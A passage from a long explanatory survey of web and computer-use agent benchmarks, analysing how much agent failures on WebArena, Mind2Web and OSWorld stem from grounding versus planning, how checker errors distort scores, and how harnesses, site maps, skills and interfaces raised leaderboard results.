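| Repeating the same action on the same page | 7 | 6.9% |
| Choosing a similar but wrong item, date or number | 6 | 5.9% |
| Click with no effect, never repaired | 4 | 3.9% |
| Other, including repeated searches and guesses | 10 | 9.8% |

Only the six wrong choices are clearly grounding errors. Scrolling loops could be either kind. An agent may keep scrolling because it doesn't recognise the information when it appears, or because it doesn't think of looking elsewhere. The harness could also be the main cause of the loops. Removing the scroll action helped AgentOccam, so a different harness might have prevented many of these 32 failures.

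The harness is the main reason for caution about this audit. GPT-5.5's highest score from the checker was 30.91%, less than half of ColorBrowserAgent's score on WebArena-Lite. Even GPT-4o, a much older model, reached 42.8% on WebArena in experiments by Miyai and colleagues. GPT-5.5 was clearly working well below its ability, and the problems in the table might not occur with a better harness.

Gan and colleagues also ran each task only once per setting. At 25 steps, adding the guide text turned 20 failures into successes and 14 successes into failures, a net gain of six tasks that could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.392$). The guides varied in quality. One nearly gave away the answer, and another directed the agent to the wrong kind of access token on GitLab.

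### Correcting a published score

If $S$ is the recorded success rate and $e$ is the share of recorded failures that were really successes, the corrected rate is

$$S' = S + e(1 - S)$$

A July 2026 audit of 150 failed runs put $e$ at 21.7%. An agent with a recorded score of 60% has 40% recorded failures, and 21.7% of 40 is 8.7 points, so its corrected score is about 69%. With the 10% rate from Gan and colleagues, it would be 64%.

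This formula leaves out wrong passes. If $f$ is the share of recorded successes that were really failures, then

$$S' = S(1 - f) + e(1 - S)$$

On WebArena, the experts in *AgentRewardBench* rejected 21% of the passes. With $f = 0.21$ and $e = 0.217$, the correction lowers the score from 60% to about 56%, instead of raising it to 69%. The two rates come from different agents and reviewers, so 56% is no better an estimate than 69%. But auditing only the failures can move the score in the wrong direction.

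The rate $e$ also depends on how good the agent is. Suppose that a benchmark has 100 tasks and that its checker always fails 10 of them, whatever the agent does. An agent that really completes 40% of the tasks, including four of those 10, gets 36 recorded successes and 64 failures, of which four (6%) are wrong. An agent that really completes 90%, including nine of the 10, gets 81 successes and 19 failures, of which nine (47%) are wrong. As agents improve, genuine failures become rarer but the faulty tasks remain, which is probably why more than half of the tasks that all three of Miyai and colleagues' models failed were faulty.

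An agent that explains its answers will also fail exact-match checks more often than one that replies with a single word. The *AgentRewardBench* figures imply that at least 35% of the failures recorded for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were marked wrongly, compared with at least 5% for Llama 3.3.

Papers don't always use the same checker. *Surfer 2* (2025), which describes an agent for websites and other software, reports results on all 812 WebArena tasks but uses a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges to assess the answers. An error rate measured for WebArena's original checks wouldn't apply to that score, or to one from *WebArena Verified*.

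## Experiments that separate grounding from planning

Correctly scoring an attempt as a failure doesn't show why it failed. To find the reasons, some researchers run oracle experiments, while others read failed attempts and sort them by cause. Oracle experiments need less guesswork about what went wrong, but each one tests only the part it replaces.

### People carry out GPT-4V's intentions

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4V describe each action in words, then used a separate grounding stage to find the element the description referred to. They compared three automatic grounding methods with an oracle, in which people read the description and picked the element. They used saved Mind2Web pages, with 30 tasks in each column below, and counted a step as correct only if it matched the recorded one.

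| How the element was found | New tasks | New websites | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V writes the element's text and type, and a program searches the page code | 16.1% | 12.1% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4V picks a numbered box on the screenshot | 20.3% | 13.9% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4V answers multiple-choice questions about 50 likely elements | 39.1% | 32.7% | 42.0% |
| People pick the element that GPT-4V described | 61.9% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

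When people did the grounding, scores were 20 to 32 points higher than with the best automatic method, which is why Zheng and colleagues called element grounding a major bottleneck. But 35% to 38% of the steps were still wrong, and in all three columns more steps went wrong before grounding than during it.

Some of those wrong steps were probably sensible actions that the recorded person didn't take. To avoid this problem, the researchers also ran 90 tasks on live websites, where a person judged whether each attempt had worked. The multiple-choice method succeeded on 37.8% of them and the oracle on 51.1%. On the saved pages, the same methods completed only 3.3% and 13.3% of tasks.

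The oracle therefore gained 12 tasks, going from 34 successes to 46, and 44 tasks still failed. Suppose that grounding errors and all other errors were independent, and that $g$ is the chance of getting through a task without a fatal grounding error. Then

$$0.378 = 0.511 \cdot g, \qquad g \approx 0.74$$

An agent that made only grounding errors would complete about 74% of the tasks, while the agent without grounding errors completed 51%. Even in this study, grounding seems to have lowered the score less than everything else combined. The real $g$ is probably lower than 0.74, because tasks that are hard to plan are likely also hard to ground. The gap between the oracle and the multiple-choice method was wider on longer tasks, as one would expect if small errors accumulate.

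Part of the grounding loss came from the harness. Zheng and colleagues examined 100 cases in which GPT-4V had described the right action but picked the wrong numbered box. In 54, the element it wanted had no usable box or label, and the model made up a label when it should have answered "NA". In the other 46, it found the right box but gave the wrong number. Selecting and labelling the boxes better could have prevented many of those 54 errors without any change to the model.

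Some of the oracle's 13-point gain may also come from people repairing incomplete intentions. A person who reads a vague description such as "click the search button" can use their own knowledge of websites to work out which button makes sense.

### Telling the model which element to find

Eight months later, *From Grounding to Planning* (Shlomov, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024), by a team at IBM, reached the opposite conclusion from the same dataset. For each recorded step, the team gave the model the action and the name of the element, for example "Click on Search", and asked it to find that element on the page. Their best system, which used GPT-4o with screenshots, found 703 of 777 elements (90.4%). Llama 2 found 87.1% using only text.

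Shlomov and colleagues then took those 703 steps and gave the model only the overall task, such as booking a flight, along with the page and the earlier actions. The model picked the recorded element 47.4% of the time, or 49.1% with a better method for shortlisting elements. Because the system had already found each of these elements by name, they attributed the drop to planning.

They also shortened the list of elements the model had to choose from, always keeping the correct one in it.

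| Elements to choose from | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| 2 | 86.1% |
| 5 | 75.3% |
| 10 | 70.4% |
| 20 | 63.7% |
| 30 | 62.3% |
| 50 | 57.8% |
| All on the page | 47.4% |

Shlomov and colleagues considered 86% a low score for a choice between two elements and took it as further evidence of weak planning, but the table is harder to interpret than that. If the model had decided on the right next step and only had to find it, accuracy should have stayed near 90% however long the list was. Accuracy fell as the list grew, which could mean that the model hadn't decided what to do, that it misread the extra elements, or that a longer list contained more equally good actions. For example, someone may fill in the destination on a flight form before the departure city, but Mind2Web accepts only the order that the recorded person used.

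IBM's grounding test was also easier than the grounding an agent has to do. It took element names from the page itself, while GPT-4V in the 2024 experiment had to find elements from descriptions it had written. When GPT-4V's description was right, its multiple-choice method found the element 50% to 68% of the time, well below IBM's 90%.

IBM's sample left out awkward cases as well. Shlomov and colleagues dropped 218 of about 1,000 sampled steps because the page contained an identical copy of the target, such as a button and a link both labelled "Jobs". Before sampling, they had dropped another 823 steps because their software hadn't listed the target element. A real agent can't skip these pages. If all the missing targets and half of the duplicates count as failures, the 90.4% falls to roughly 72%. This estimate is a bit harsh because both "Jobs" elements may lead to the same page. Many of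 the system's 74 misses weren't its fault either. For example, "Click on 5" could refer to five beds or to the fifth of July. In one place the paper attributes about half of the misses to faults in Mind2Web, and in another it attributes 65% to them.

Even 72% is far above 49%, so the IBM study is good evidence that finding a named element was not the main problem for GPT-4o. It is much weaker evidence about grounding in the broad sense, which includes matching the words of the task to what is on the page. A model must do this to choose the highest-rated Cadillac dealer from a list, and IBM's design counts any mistake in doing so as a planning error.

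### Human plans on live websites

Aghzal and colleagues did the reverse of the 2024 oracle experiment and replaced the plan. They used 104 tasks from Mind2Web-Live, a benchmark on live websites for which experts had marked the intermediate states that a successful attempt must pass through. gpt-5-nano turned these states into short plans, which the researchers corrected by hand. An agent then worked through each plan one sub-goal at a time.

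Even with a correct plan, gpt-5-nano completed only 36.4% of the tasks, claude-haiku-4.5 29.2% and gemini-flash-2.5 17.3%. Aghzal and colleagues concluded that low-level execution is the main bottleneck. They also found that the action format strongly affected how often gpt-5-nano tried to use elements that weren't on the page.

| Action format | How the model acts | Invalid actions |
|---|---|---|
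| Full action | Writes out the action and the element itself | 34% |
| Action number | Picks from a list of the actions possible on the page | 2% |
| Expanded set | Clicks and fills in forms by element number, and can also open an address or search Google | 3% |

The 36.4% appears to come from the expanded set, so invalid actions can't explain much of the failure rate. Of the agent's actions, 34.2% changed nothing on the page, and 32.0% of the web addresses it opened directly didn't exist. It also took 16.7% of its actions outside the website it was supposed to use, often after a Google search. In 10.4% of the failures, it repeated the same action more than three times.

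In one failure, the agent was supposed to filter a list by the Safety department but clicked a button labelled "Safety", which opened a page about the company's safety practices. This is clearly a grounding error. Another published run is harder to classify. The task was to find the deals for the Great Escape park on the Six Flags website. The agent found the right menu and tried to select the park, but the command failed. It reopened the menu and tried twice more. It had the right control and the right goal each time, but it didn't find another way to get to the park's page.

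Aghzal and colleagues count both kinds of failure as execution failures. Their plans left many decisions to that stage, since the average plan had about three sub-goals and took about seven actions to carry out. For example, the human plan for the Six Flags task was to go to the park's page and then to its ticket store, with no instructions on what to do if the menu didn't work. The experiment shows that a correct outline isn't enough for these models, but it doesn't show that the remaining failures were mostly grounding errors. To test that, the researchers would have had to supply the right page elements too.

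Another result suggests that planning matters more than the main finding implies. When the models worked from their own plans, letting them revise the plan once after exploring the site improved both sub-goal completion and task success. The revised plans were less like the human ones but easier to carry out, probably because they were based on what the models had found on the site.

The scores are also somewhat uncertain. gpt-5-nano judged whether each attempt had succeeded, including its own, and people who checked 50 of these verdicts agreed with 43. The agents saw only text, so the study doesn't show how a model would do with screenshots. Some tasks may have failed because of problems with the websites, which are common on the live web.

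### What went wrong in 122 failed attempts

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* reviews 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures, and finds that grounding accounted for far fewer failures than planning. Of the 150 attempts, 93 were web tasks from WebArena, VisualWebArena, WorkArena and AssistantBench, and the other 57 were desktop tasks from OSWorld.

GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model independently read and labelled every attempt, including the screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 attempts, including all those the models disagreed on. They removed 16 attempts that had actually succeeded, 7 with broken tasks and 5 with too little evidence. Five of the broken tasks came from AssistantBench, which uses the live web, where agents ran into CAPTCHAs and search engines that didn't work.

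The remaining 122 attempts were genuine failures. The auditors attributed 39.3% of them to verification and feedback, 35.2% to planning, and 13.9% to execution and grounding. The rest didn't fit these categories or were unclear. The auditors gave each failure one label, based on the earliest mistake that made the attempt fail.

Repeated actions that changed nothing were the most common type, with 36 cases. In one WorkArena attempt, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". The auditors classified such a loop as a feedback failure if the agent had a workable plan but failed to detect that its action had no effect, and as a planning failure if it couldn't produce another approach.

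This distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because a judge has to infer from the agent's written reasoning whether the agent noticed. The two model judges agreed reasonably well on whether an attempt had really failed, with a kappa of 0.71 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Their kappa on the cause of the failure was only 0.41, so the percentages are much less certain than their decimal places suggest.

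### The same failures under other definitions

The auditors published a count for each type of failure, so the same 122 attempts can be sorted again under different definitions of grounding. In the table below, the narrow definition counts only failures of element grounding. The broad one also counts failures to connect the agent's intentions to what the page shows, including the page's response to an action.

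| What went wrong | Failures | Auditors' label | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong control or position | 9 | Execution | Grounding | Grounding |
| Repeated an action that changed nothing | 36 | Feedback | Feedback | Grounding |
| Relied on a feature that doesn't exist | 5 | Planning | Planning | Grounding |
| Checked the result wrongly or not at all | 4 | Feedback | Feedback | Grounding |
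| Kept planning without finding an alternative | 20 | Planning | Planning | Planning |
| Broke a condition of the task | 18 | Planning | Instruction following | Instruction following |
| Stopped too early | 8 | Feedback | Other | Other |
| Gave an invalid command or hit a tool's limits | 6 | Execution | Other | Other |
| Lost information from earlier steps | 2 | Execution | Other | Other |
| Other or unclear | 14 | – | Other | Other |

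Grounding causes 9 of the 122 failures (7.4%) under the narrow definition and 54 (44.3%) under the broad one. Most of the difference comes from the 36 repeated actions. Planning failures fall only slightly, from 25 to 20. Both figures are well below the auditors' 43 because the auditors counted broken task conditions as planning errors.

A third definition makes planning the main cause of failure. *OSReward (2026)*, a project on judging computer-use agents, classifies repetitive action loops, stopping too early and not knowing the software as reasoning and planning errors. By that definition, at least 69 of the 122 failures (56.6%) would be planning errors.

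These totals are only approximate, because each category is counted as a whole and the attempts within it probably differ. Some of the 36 agents may have misread the page, while others may have seen that nothing had changed and clicked again anyway. Some evidence suggests that noticing changes is only part of the problem for strong models. When Enomoto and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a list of what had changed on the page after each action, its WorkArena score rose by only three points.

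The same ambiguity affects other failure counts, including Gan and colleagues' audit of WebArena-Lite, where scrolling loops were the most common failure. *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents (2026)* reports that 42% to 49% of the failures of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma, a smaller open model, came from getting stuck partway through a task. The paper treats this as a planning weakness and recommends training agents with explicit sub-goals. But when Aghzal and colleagues gave their agents correct sub-goals, the agents still failed on nearly two-thirds of the tasks, so sub-goals alone may not be enough to get an agent unstuck.

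### Models, page formats and tasks

Definitions explain much of the disagreement, but the studies also tested different systems in different ways.

| Study | Agents tested | What the agents saw | Who judged the attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, January 2024 | GPT-4V | Screenshots and page code | Match with the recorded step, and people for live sites |
| Shlomov and colleagues, September 2024 | Mainly GPT-4o | Screenshots and a list of elements | Match with the recorded step |
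| Aghzal and colleagues, March 2026 | gpt-5-nano, claude-haiku-4.5, gemini-flash-2.5 | Text only | gpt-5-nano |
| *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, July 2026 | Agents from earlier public test runs | Varied by benchmark | Two models and two groups of people |

Grounding seems to cause a larger share of failures in weaker models. *DSAgentBench (2026)*, which tests agents on desktop data-science tasks, attributes 97% to 98% of the open models' failures to grounding. GPT-4o also failed mainly because of grounding. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were better at grounding, and their failures included errors in code, terminal use and reasoning. However, the failures examined for the open models came from runs with only screenshots, while the other models also had an accessibility tree, so this difference in input may explain part of the contrast.

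The best evidence on the effect of page format comes from *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026). It tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on seven self-hosted websites, both with screenshots alone and with the page as text. On the unmodified sites, the models' pass rates were 21 to 51 percentage points lower with screenshots alone. The two setups also used different harnesses, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

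The types of failure also differed between text and screenshots. The researchers made controlled changes to the sites and classified the failures that followed. With text, 75% of failures across six agents were cases where the agent declared that it had finished although a required change was missing. With screenshots alone, 57% were action failures, such as repeating an action without making progress.

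The main experiment also compares abilities without labeling failures afterwards. The agent attempted each of 519 tasks twice, once on the normal website and once after a change that made one ability more important. Changes that tested grounding, for example, added decoy items or moved a label away from its field. Changes that tested planning hid a prerequisite or scrambled the dates on records. Changes that tested verification made the site display "Saved" without saving anything. The agent's instruction and the conditions for success stayed the same.

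Averaged over the six text-based agents, the pass rate fell by about 26 points on the grounding changes, 17 on the planning changes, and 33 each on the verification and backtracking changes (backtracking means giving up on a blocked path and trying another). These drops depend on how severe the researchers made each change, and they don't measure how often such problems occur on ordinary websites. Explaining failures only by grounding and planning leaves out something important, because an agent can choose the right steps and the right buttons and still fail by believing a false message. When a site reported a change that it hadn't made, the agents failed 70% of the time.

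A benchmark's design can make one kind of error almost inevitable. *AgentVQA* (Gupta, Konan and colleagues, 2026) turned 200 steps from web and phone tasks into multiple-choice questions about screenshots, which left almost nothing to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, at 47.0%, compared with about 25% for guessing among four options. The researchers found that most errors came from failing to locate the right part of the screen, and few from misunderstanding the task. They had removed questions that were too easy, so 47% does not estimate how often an agent clicks correctly in normal use.

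Even this test doesn't isolate grounding completely. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.0% when it answered without extended reasoning, so finding an element on a difficult screen depends partly on reasoning. Removing the record of earlier actions also lowered five models' scores by an average of about 10 points on two of the source datasets.

*EgoUseBench (2026)* shows that the main cause of failure can change with the setting. Its users refer to things in a first-person view, and the agent has to find the matching item on a website. In the ordinary computer-use setting, 90.2% of failures were failures to make this match, which is grounding in the broad sense. In the online setting, where the user's request can change partway through, two of the four models failed mainly by pursuing the wrong target, for example by continuing with the old request. The other two still failed mainly at matching.

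None of the four main studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Yin et al. and Gupta et al. came closer with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, but one study altered the websites to make the tasks harder and the other used single questions. The *DSAgentBench* results suggest that grounding will account for a smaller share of failures as models improve, though the *AgentVQA* results suggest that hard screenshots will still cause errors, at least for agents without the page's text.

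## How WebArena scores rose and what the best agents still miss

In 2023 the best agent in the original WebArena experiments completed 14.41% of the 812 tasks. By February 2026 the leading agent completed nearly three-quarters of them. The models had improved greatly, but developers had also started giving agents information about WebArena's websites in advance, and the success rates don't show how much each change contributed.

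### Scores on the original tasks

Most of the figures below come from Steel.dev's public leaderboard, which lists dated WebArena results with notes on how each team ran its agent.

| Date | Agent | Main model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Original WebArena agent | GPT-4 | 14.4% |
| August 2024 | Jace.AI's AWA-1.5 | Undisclosed | 57.1% |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator | A GPT-4o variant trained to use computers | 58.1% |
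| February 2025 | IBM's CUGA | Undisclosed | 61.7% |
| October 2025 | Surfer 2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3 | 69.6% |
| December 2025 | ColorBrowserAgent | GPT-5 | 71.2% |
| January 2026 | OpAgent | Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% |
| February 2026 | WebTactix | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.2% |

WebTactix reports 74.3%, but it leaves 13 tasks out of the calculation. Its agent completed 594 tasks, or 73.2% of the full set. The Surfer 2 paper corrected 71 tasks before testing its agent, which scored 67.4% without those corrections.

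Small gaps in the table mean little. In October 2026 NVIDIA reported 50.86% for a heavily compressed version of its Nemotron 3.5 Bolt model and 50.25% for the uncompressed one. Compression is unlikely to have made the model better, so the five-task difference is probably due to chance.

The top score has risen by less than four points since October 2025. One likely reason is that many of the remaining tasks are faulty. Miyai and colleagues judged about a fifth of the tasks they covered to be broken or ambiguous.

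### Scores on WebArena Verified

WebArena Verified covers the same tasks with repaired instructions and stricter checks, so its scores aren't comparable with those in the table above. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported scores of 67.3% for GPT-5.4 and 65.4% for GPT-5.2. Both models could use page code as well as screenshots.

In November, *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) introduced a family of models trained to operate computers. The largest scored 73.9% on all 812 WebArena tasks. Its developers compared it with other companies' models, running some themselves and using published scores for the rest. Claude Fable 5 scored 71.3%. For 14 of the models, the report also gives results on ScreenSpot-Pro, where a model has to find a described control in a screenshot of professional software.

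| Model | Finding a control (ScreenSpot-Pro) | WebArena Verified |
|---|---|---|
| NorthCUA-Pro | 93.3% | 73.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 67.7% | 71.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.0% | 71.6% |
| NorthCUA-Mini | 92.4% | 70.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.1% | 70.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 81.2% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.9% | 69.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.3% | 67.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 60.1% | 67.5% |
| NorthCUA-Nano | 72.9% | 67.2% |
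| Qwen3.8-Max | 84.5% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 77.6% | 65.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 56.7% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68.9% | 55.3% |

The first column is a fairly pure measure of element grounding, and its correlation with the second is only about 0.3 across the eleven models from other developers. Kimi-K3 ties with GPT-6 Astra on the web tasks despite finding far fewer controls. NorthCUA-Mini beats the smaller NorthCUA-Nano by almost 20 points at finding controls but by only 3 on WebArena Verified.

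This is good evidence that locating controls by sight no longer limits these scores much. One reason is that the NorthCUA agents also receive a structured list of the page's elements, so they rarely depend on the screenshot alone. The comparison doesn't test broad grounding, such as recognising which of two similar reports answers the question.

Scores on WebArena Verified have also risen much less than scores on OSWorld-Verified, a test of desktop tasks. GPT-5.2 scored 65.4% on WebArena Verified and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69.7%, while on OSWorld-Verified they scored 47.3% and 83.2%. Either the web tasks that agents still fail require abilities that newer models haven't gained, or the test still contains tasks that a good agent can't pass.

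### Stronger models

WebArena scores rose from about 14% to 61.7%. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of agent failures, attributes the rise to a design that many teams converged on, with separate parts for planning, acting and remembering. But the models also changed over the same period, and IBM hasn't disclosed which model its 61.7% agent used.

A better comparison holds either the model or the harness fixed. *WebNavigator* (2026), which gives an agent a map of each site, includes results for several harnesses that all use GPT-4o. The original WebArena agent scored 21.1%, the standard BrowserGym agent 31.4%, AgentOccam 42.9%, and the agent with the map 49.9%, a range of 29 points. Replacing GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Pro in that last harness raised the score by another 13 points, to 63.3%.

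The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) similarly attributes results above 70% to a strong model combined with a specialised harness. It also notes that model size alone doesn't determine the ranking, since one agent built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat several larger models in BrowserGym.

A stronger model can improve both grounding and planning, and those gains carry over to new sites. But some apparent gains in model strength come from changes to the model's input. For example, OpenAI first reported 64.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex on OSWorld-Verified, then 74.0% with a setting that keeps screenshots at their original resolution.

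Training on computer tasks helps small models most. NorthCUA-Nano, which has 9 billion parameters, scored 54.9% on WebArena Verified after general training on screens and controls. Learning from verified demonstrations of long tasks raised its score to 64.2%. Reinforcement learning on about 1,500 desktop and 500 web tasks then raised it to 67.2%, level with GPT-5.4. NorthCUA-Pro gained almost nothing from the demonstrations (69.1% to 69.6%) and more from reinforcement learning, which raised its score to 73.9%.

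### Prompts written for kinds of site

*Surfer 2* uses existing models without further training. The model o3 breaks the task into sub-goals, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 works through them from screenshots alone. When Claude describes a control, Holo1.5 converts the description into screen coordinates. A judge model checks each proposed answer, and the agent keeps working if the evidence is missing.

For WebArena, the developers added short opening prompts for different categories of site, loosely following OpenAI's practice of writing a prompt for each one. The prompts supply knowledge about particular kinds of site, so they wouldn't help on an unfamiliar kind, although the rest of the system would still work there. The developers didn't measure how much the prompts helped on WebArena, but they found that minor changes of wording could change accuracy by 5 to 10%, so the effect may be substantial.

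Surfer 2's developers estimate that even the best models for locating controls fail on 5% to 8% of elements. If every step needed such a model and every miss were fatal, a ten-step task would succeed only 43% to 60% of the time. Surfer 2 completed 69.6% of the WebArena tasks, so it must recover from many of its misses or avoid them by using the keyboard.

Given ten attempts at each task, the agent solved 84.9% of tasks at least once. The developers concluded that most of its failures came from getting stuck while exploring rather than from a fixed inability to reason about the task. That is plausible, but more attempts also make it more likely that the agent passes through a lucky guess or a lenient judge. A user would still need some way to tell which attempt had worked.

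### A map of the site

An agent usually sees one page at a time and has to guess what the rest of the site contains. *WebNavigator* removes much of this guesswork by mapping the site before the task starts. A program opens the homepage, clicks the controls it finds, saves each new page as a screenshot and as text, and records which click led to which page. On later pages it tries only the controls that weren't on the page before, and it skips hazardous operations and links to other sites. The program doesn't use a language model, so building the map uses no tokens.

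During a task, the agent describes the page it needs, for example "page to edit product information". A search through the saved screenshots finds the 30 closest matches, a model picks one, and the program clicks along the shortest route to that page.

WebArena's task 760 is to show the route from Allentown, Pennsylvania, to the home of a customer, Amanda Kim. An ordinary agent followed misleading cues on the page and stopped too early. The agent with the maps jumped to the customer's record in the shop's administration site, read the city, and jumped to the directions page on the map site.

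The maps helped most on the 48 tasks that involve more than one site. The agent completed 35 of them (72.9%) with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half with GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. AgentOccam with GPT-4o completed 25.0%, and IBM's CUGA completed 35.4%. A single task changes the score by about two percentage points, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large.

Most of the benefit came from knowing what pages existed. On the forum tasks, the agent scored 63.2% with a map one level deep and 75.5% with a map four levels deep. Replacing the model that picks from the 30 matches with one of only 8 billion parameters didn't lower the score. The agent still needed to choose among the matches, though. When it always went to the first one, Gemini's success rate on the multi-site tasks fell from 72.9% to 54.2%.

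The map is site knowledge, and it handles the route-finding part of planning. The agent still has to decide which page it needs and recognise it among the matches, which is broad grounding. The method works only on sites that the program has explored. This exploration is automatic, so preparing for a new site takes computer time instead of a person's time. The developers also used it for 136 live websites.

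### Tips from earlier failures

Wang and colleagues built ColorBrowserAgent around GPT-5 and added site knowledge from human experts. During an exploratory phase, the experts looked at failed attempts and wrote tips on how the site works, without giving the solution to the task. This took less than one person-day and produced 52 tips: 18 for the shop's administration site, 13 for GitLab, 9 for the shop, 7 for the map and 5 for the forum. The harness looks up relevant tips by page address, by keyword and by visual similarity, and a second component keeps a running summary of what the agent has done.

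On WebArena-Lite, the full system scored 72.6%, compared with 65.4% without the tips and 68.8% without the summaries. The reported gain from adding both implies that a plain GPT-5 agent scored about 62%, so the model and the ordinary harness account for most of the full system's score.

People wrote the tips after watching agents fail on WebArena's websites, which gives the system an advantage on WebArena even if no tip contains an answer. When Wang and colleagues used the tips, unchanged, on WebChoreArena, success rose from 34.4% to 47.4%. The tips therefore also help with new and harder tasks, but WebChoreArena uses the same websites, and someone would have to write new tips for an unfamiliar site.

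Site knowledge can also hurt, as when AgentOccam's score fell after its developers added SteP's hand-written strategies.

### Skills

A skill is a stored procedure for something an agent does often, such as filtering a list. Skills can come from recordings of people, the agent's own attempts or training. BrowserBC, which distils skills from recordings, reportedly raised success from 60% to 81% on the hard subset of WebArena Verified. Scores on that subset aren't comparable with scores on the full set.

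*SKILL.nb* (2026) describes an agent that starts with no stored knowledge and turns its successes into executable skills as it works through the tasks. It scored 53.7% on all 812 tasks of WebArena Verified, 3.9 points above the next-best method. By the later tasks, the agent has made hundreds of attempts on the same few websites, so part of what it stores is knowledge of those sites.

An agent can use a skill and still fail. *WebXSkill* (2026) tested GPT-5 on WebArena, and one version of its system offered skills as guidance but left the agent to carry out each action itself. The agent used at least one skill in 68.9% of its successful attempts and 68.8% of its failed ones. Success depended on how well it carried out the steps. When the system ran skills more directly, the agent used them more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, but the skills may simply have covered the easier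 tasks better.

*Back to Basics* (2026) builds skills into the model by having it practise basic web operations. Practice raised a single agent's success on individual operations from 55.3% to 80.3%. Two of the practice sites reused WebArena's forum and GitLab data, so the researchers also reported WebArena-Lite results without the forum and GitLab sites. On the remaining sites, their trained agent, which has a separate planner, scored 8.9 points higher than an untrained agent without a planner. It scored only 4.8 points higher than an untrained agent with a planner, and that gain could be chance ($p = 0.10$). Part of the 8.9 points therefore came from the planner.

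Practising skills of this kind teaches an agent grounding and how forms and menus usually work. That knowledge should carry over to unseen sites better than a tip about one shop's reports page, and the WebArena-Lite result modestly supports this.

### A different interface to the page

*WEB$HELL* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) kept the same model but replaced the browser view it works from. Its software converts each page into objects that are either pieces of information or possible actions. Each object has an address, a value, and a list of related objects that give it context. For a drop-down menu, the value shows that the agent can select something and lists the options, and the context shows that the options are clothing sizes. The agent can search the saved pages for a word, read one part of a page, or carry out an action by its address. After each action, the software reports what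 changed.

Kim and colleagues compared their interface with three others, using GPT-5.6 Luna and a limit of 50 turns for each. On 789 tasks from WebArena Verified, their interface scored 67.9%. The best of the others, which combined web search, a browser and saved files, scored 57.8%. Across WebArena Verified and a second navigation test, the new interface also needed an average of 15 turns instead of 24.

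The main experiment leaves out a strong alternative, a simpler combination of search and browser without the saved files. It scored 74.0% in a preliminary test on 100 WebArena Verified tasks, though with such a small sample that figure could easily be several points too high. Kim and colleagues dropped this combination because it cost more to run, but without it the main experiment doesn't show that the new interface is the most accurate one.

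One published case shows how unclear labels can make an agent seem to plan badly. The agent had to find an old article in a news archive. The rival interface showed the archive's search form as an unlabelled text box and a button, and the agent ignored it and clicked "load more" until it ran out of turns. Someone reading only the list of actions would call this a failure to change strategy. When the software kept the label attached to the search box, the agent searched and found the article.

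This improvement is grounding in the broad sense, because it gives the agent the purpose of each control. The conversion follows fixed rules for standard page code, so it needs no site-specific preparation and should work on most unseen sites, but less well on pages whose developers left out labels or drew the controls as images.

### Where the best agents still fail

*WebNavigator* examines every failed attempt by its Gemini 2.5 Pro agent. Only 12.4% of the failures came from going to the wrong page. In 58.7%, the agent reached the right page but then gave a wrong answer, used the wrong format, missed a condition of the task or misjudged whether it had finished. Another 9.1% ran out of steps, and 19.8% were due to faulty tasks or websites.

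Their largest category mixes several kinds of error, including wrong answers, which may be misreadings (grounding in the broad sense), and missed conditions, which are failures of instruction following. Few of these errors sound like poor planning, partly because the map already supplied much of the plan.

Agents without such a map still do badly on tasks that span several sites. *NorthCUA Technical Report* reports that NorthCUA-Pro completed 76.3% of single-site tasks and 35.4% (17 of 48) of multi-site ones. The agent had up to 100 steps, so the step limit is probably not the main problem. Multi-site tasks require it to carry a fact or a condition from one site to another.

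The larger budget raises the overall score a little. Of the 600 successful attempts, 24 took at least 50 decisions, and the longest took 93. Those 24 would very likely have failed under WebArena's original limit of 30 actions, lowering the overall score by about three points.

Smaller models often take many steps before they fail. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) found that two 8-billion-parameter models took 2.5 and 2.8 times as many steps when they failed as when they succeeded, largely because they repeated themselves. Many other failures ended with the agent declaring the task done after drifting from what the user wanted. NorthCUA-Pro's failures had a median of 15.5 decisions, against 10 for its successes. The tests differ, but this smaller gap suggests that loops cause a smaller share of failures in stronger models.

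Strong agents also recover from mistakes that would have ended an attempt in 2023. NorthCUA-Pro was asked to find the best-selling brand in the first quarter of 2022. It tried to set the sales report to "Quarter", an option that doesn't exist. It then opened the menu, saw only day, month and year, chose month, entered 1 January and 31 March as the dates, and read off the right answer.

### Office work in the browser

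On 8 December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* reported results on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents saw only screenshots and acted through clicks and keystrokes. They had no accessibility tree, and much of Excel's grid isn't in the page code anyway because the site draws it as an image. A program checked each saved file against each requirement and gave partial credit. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%.

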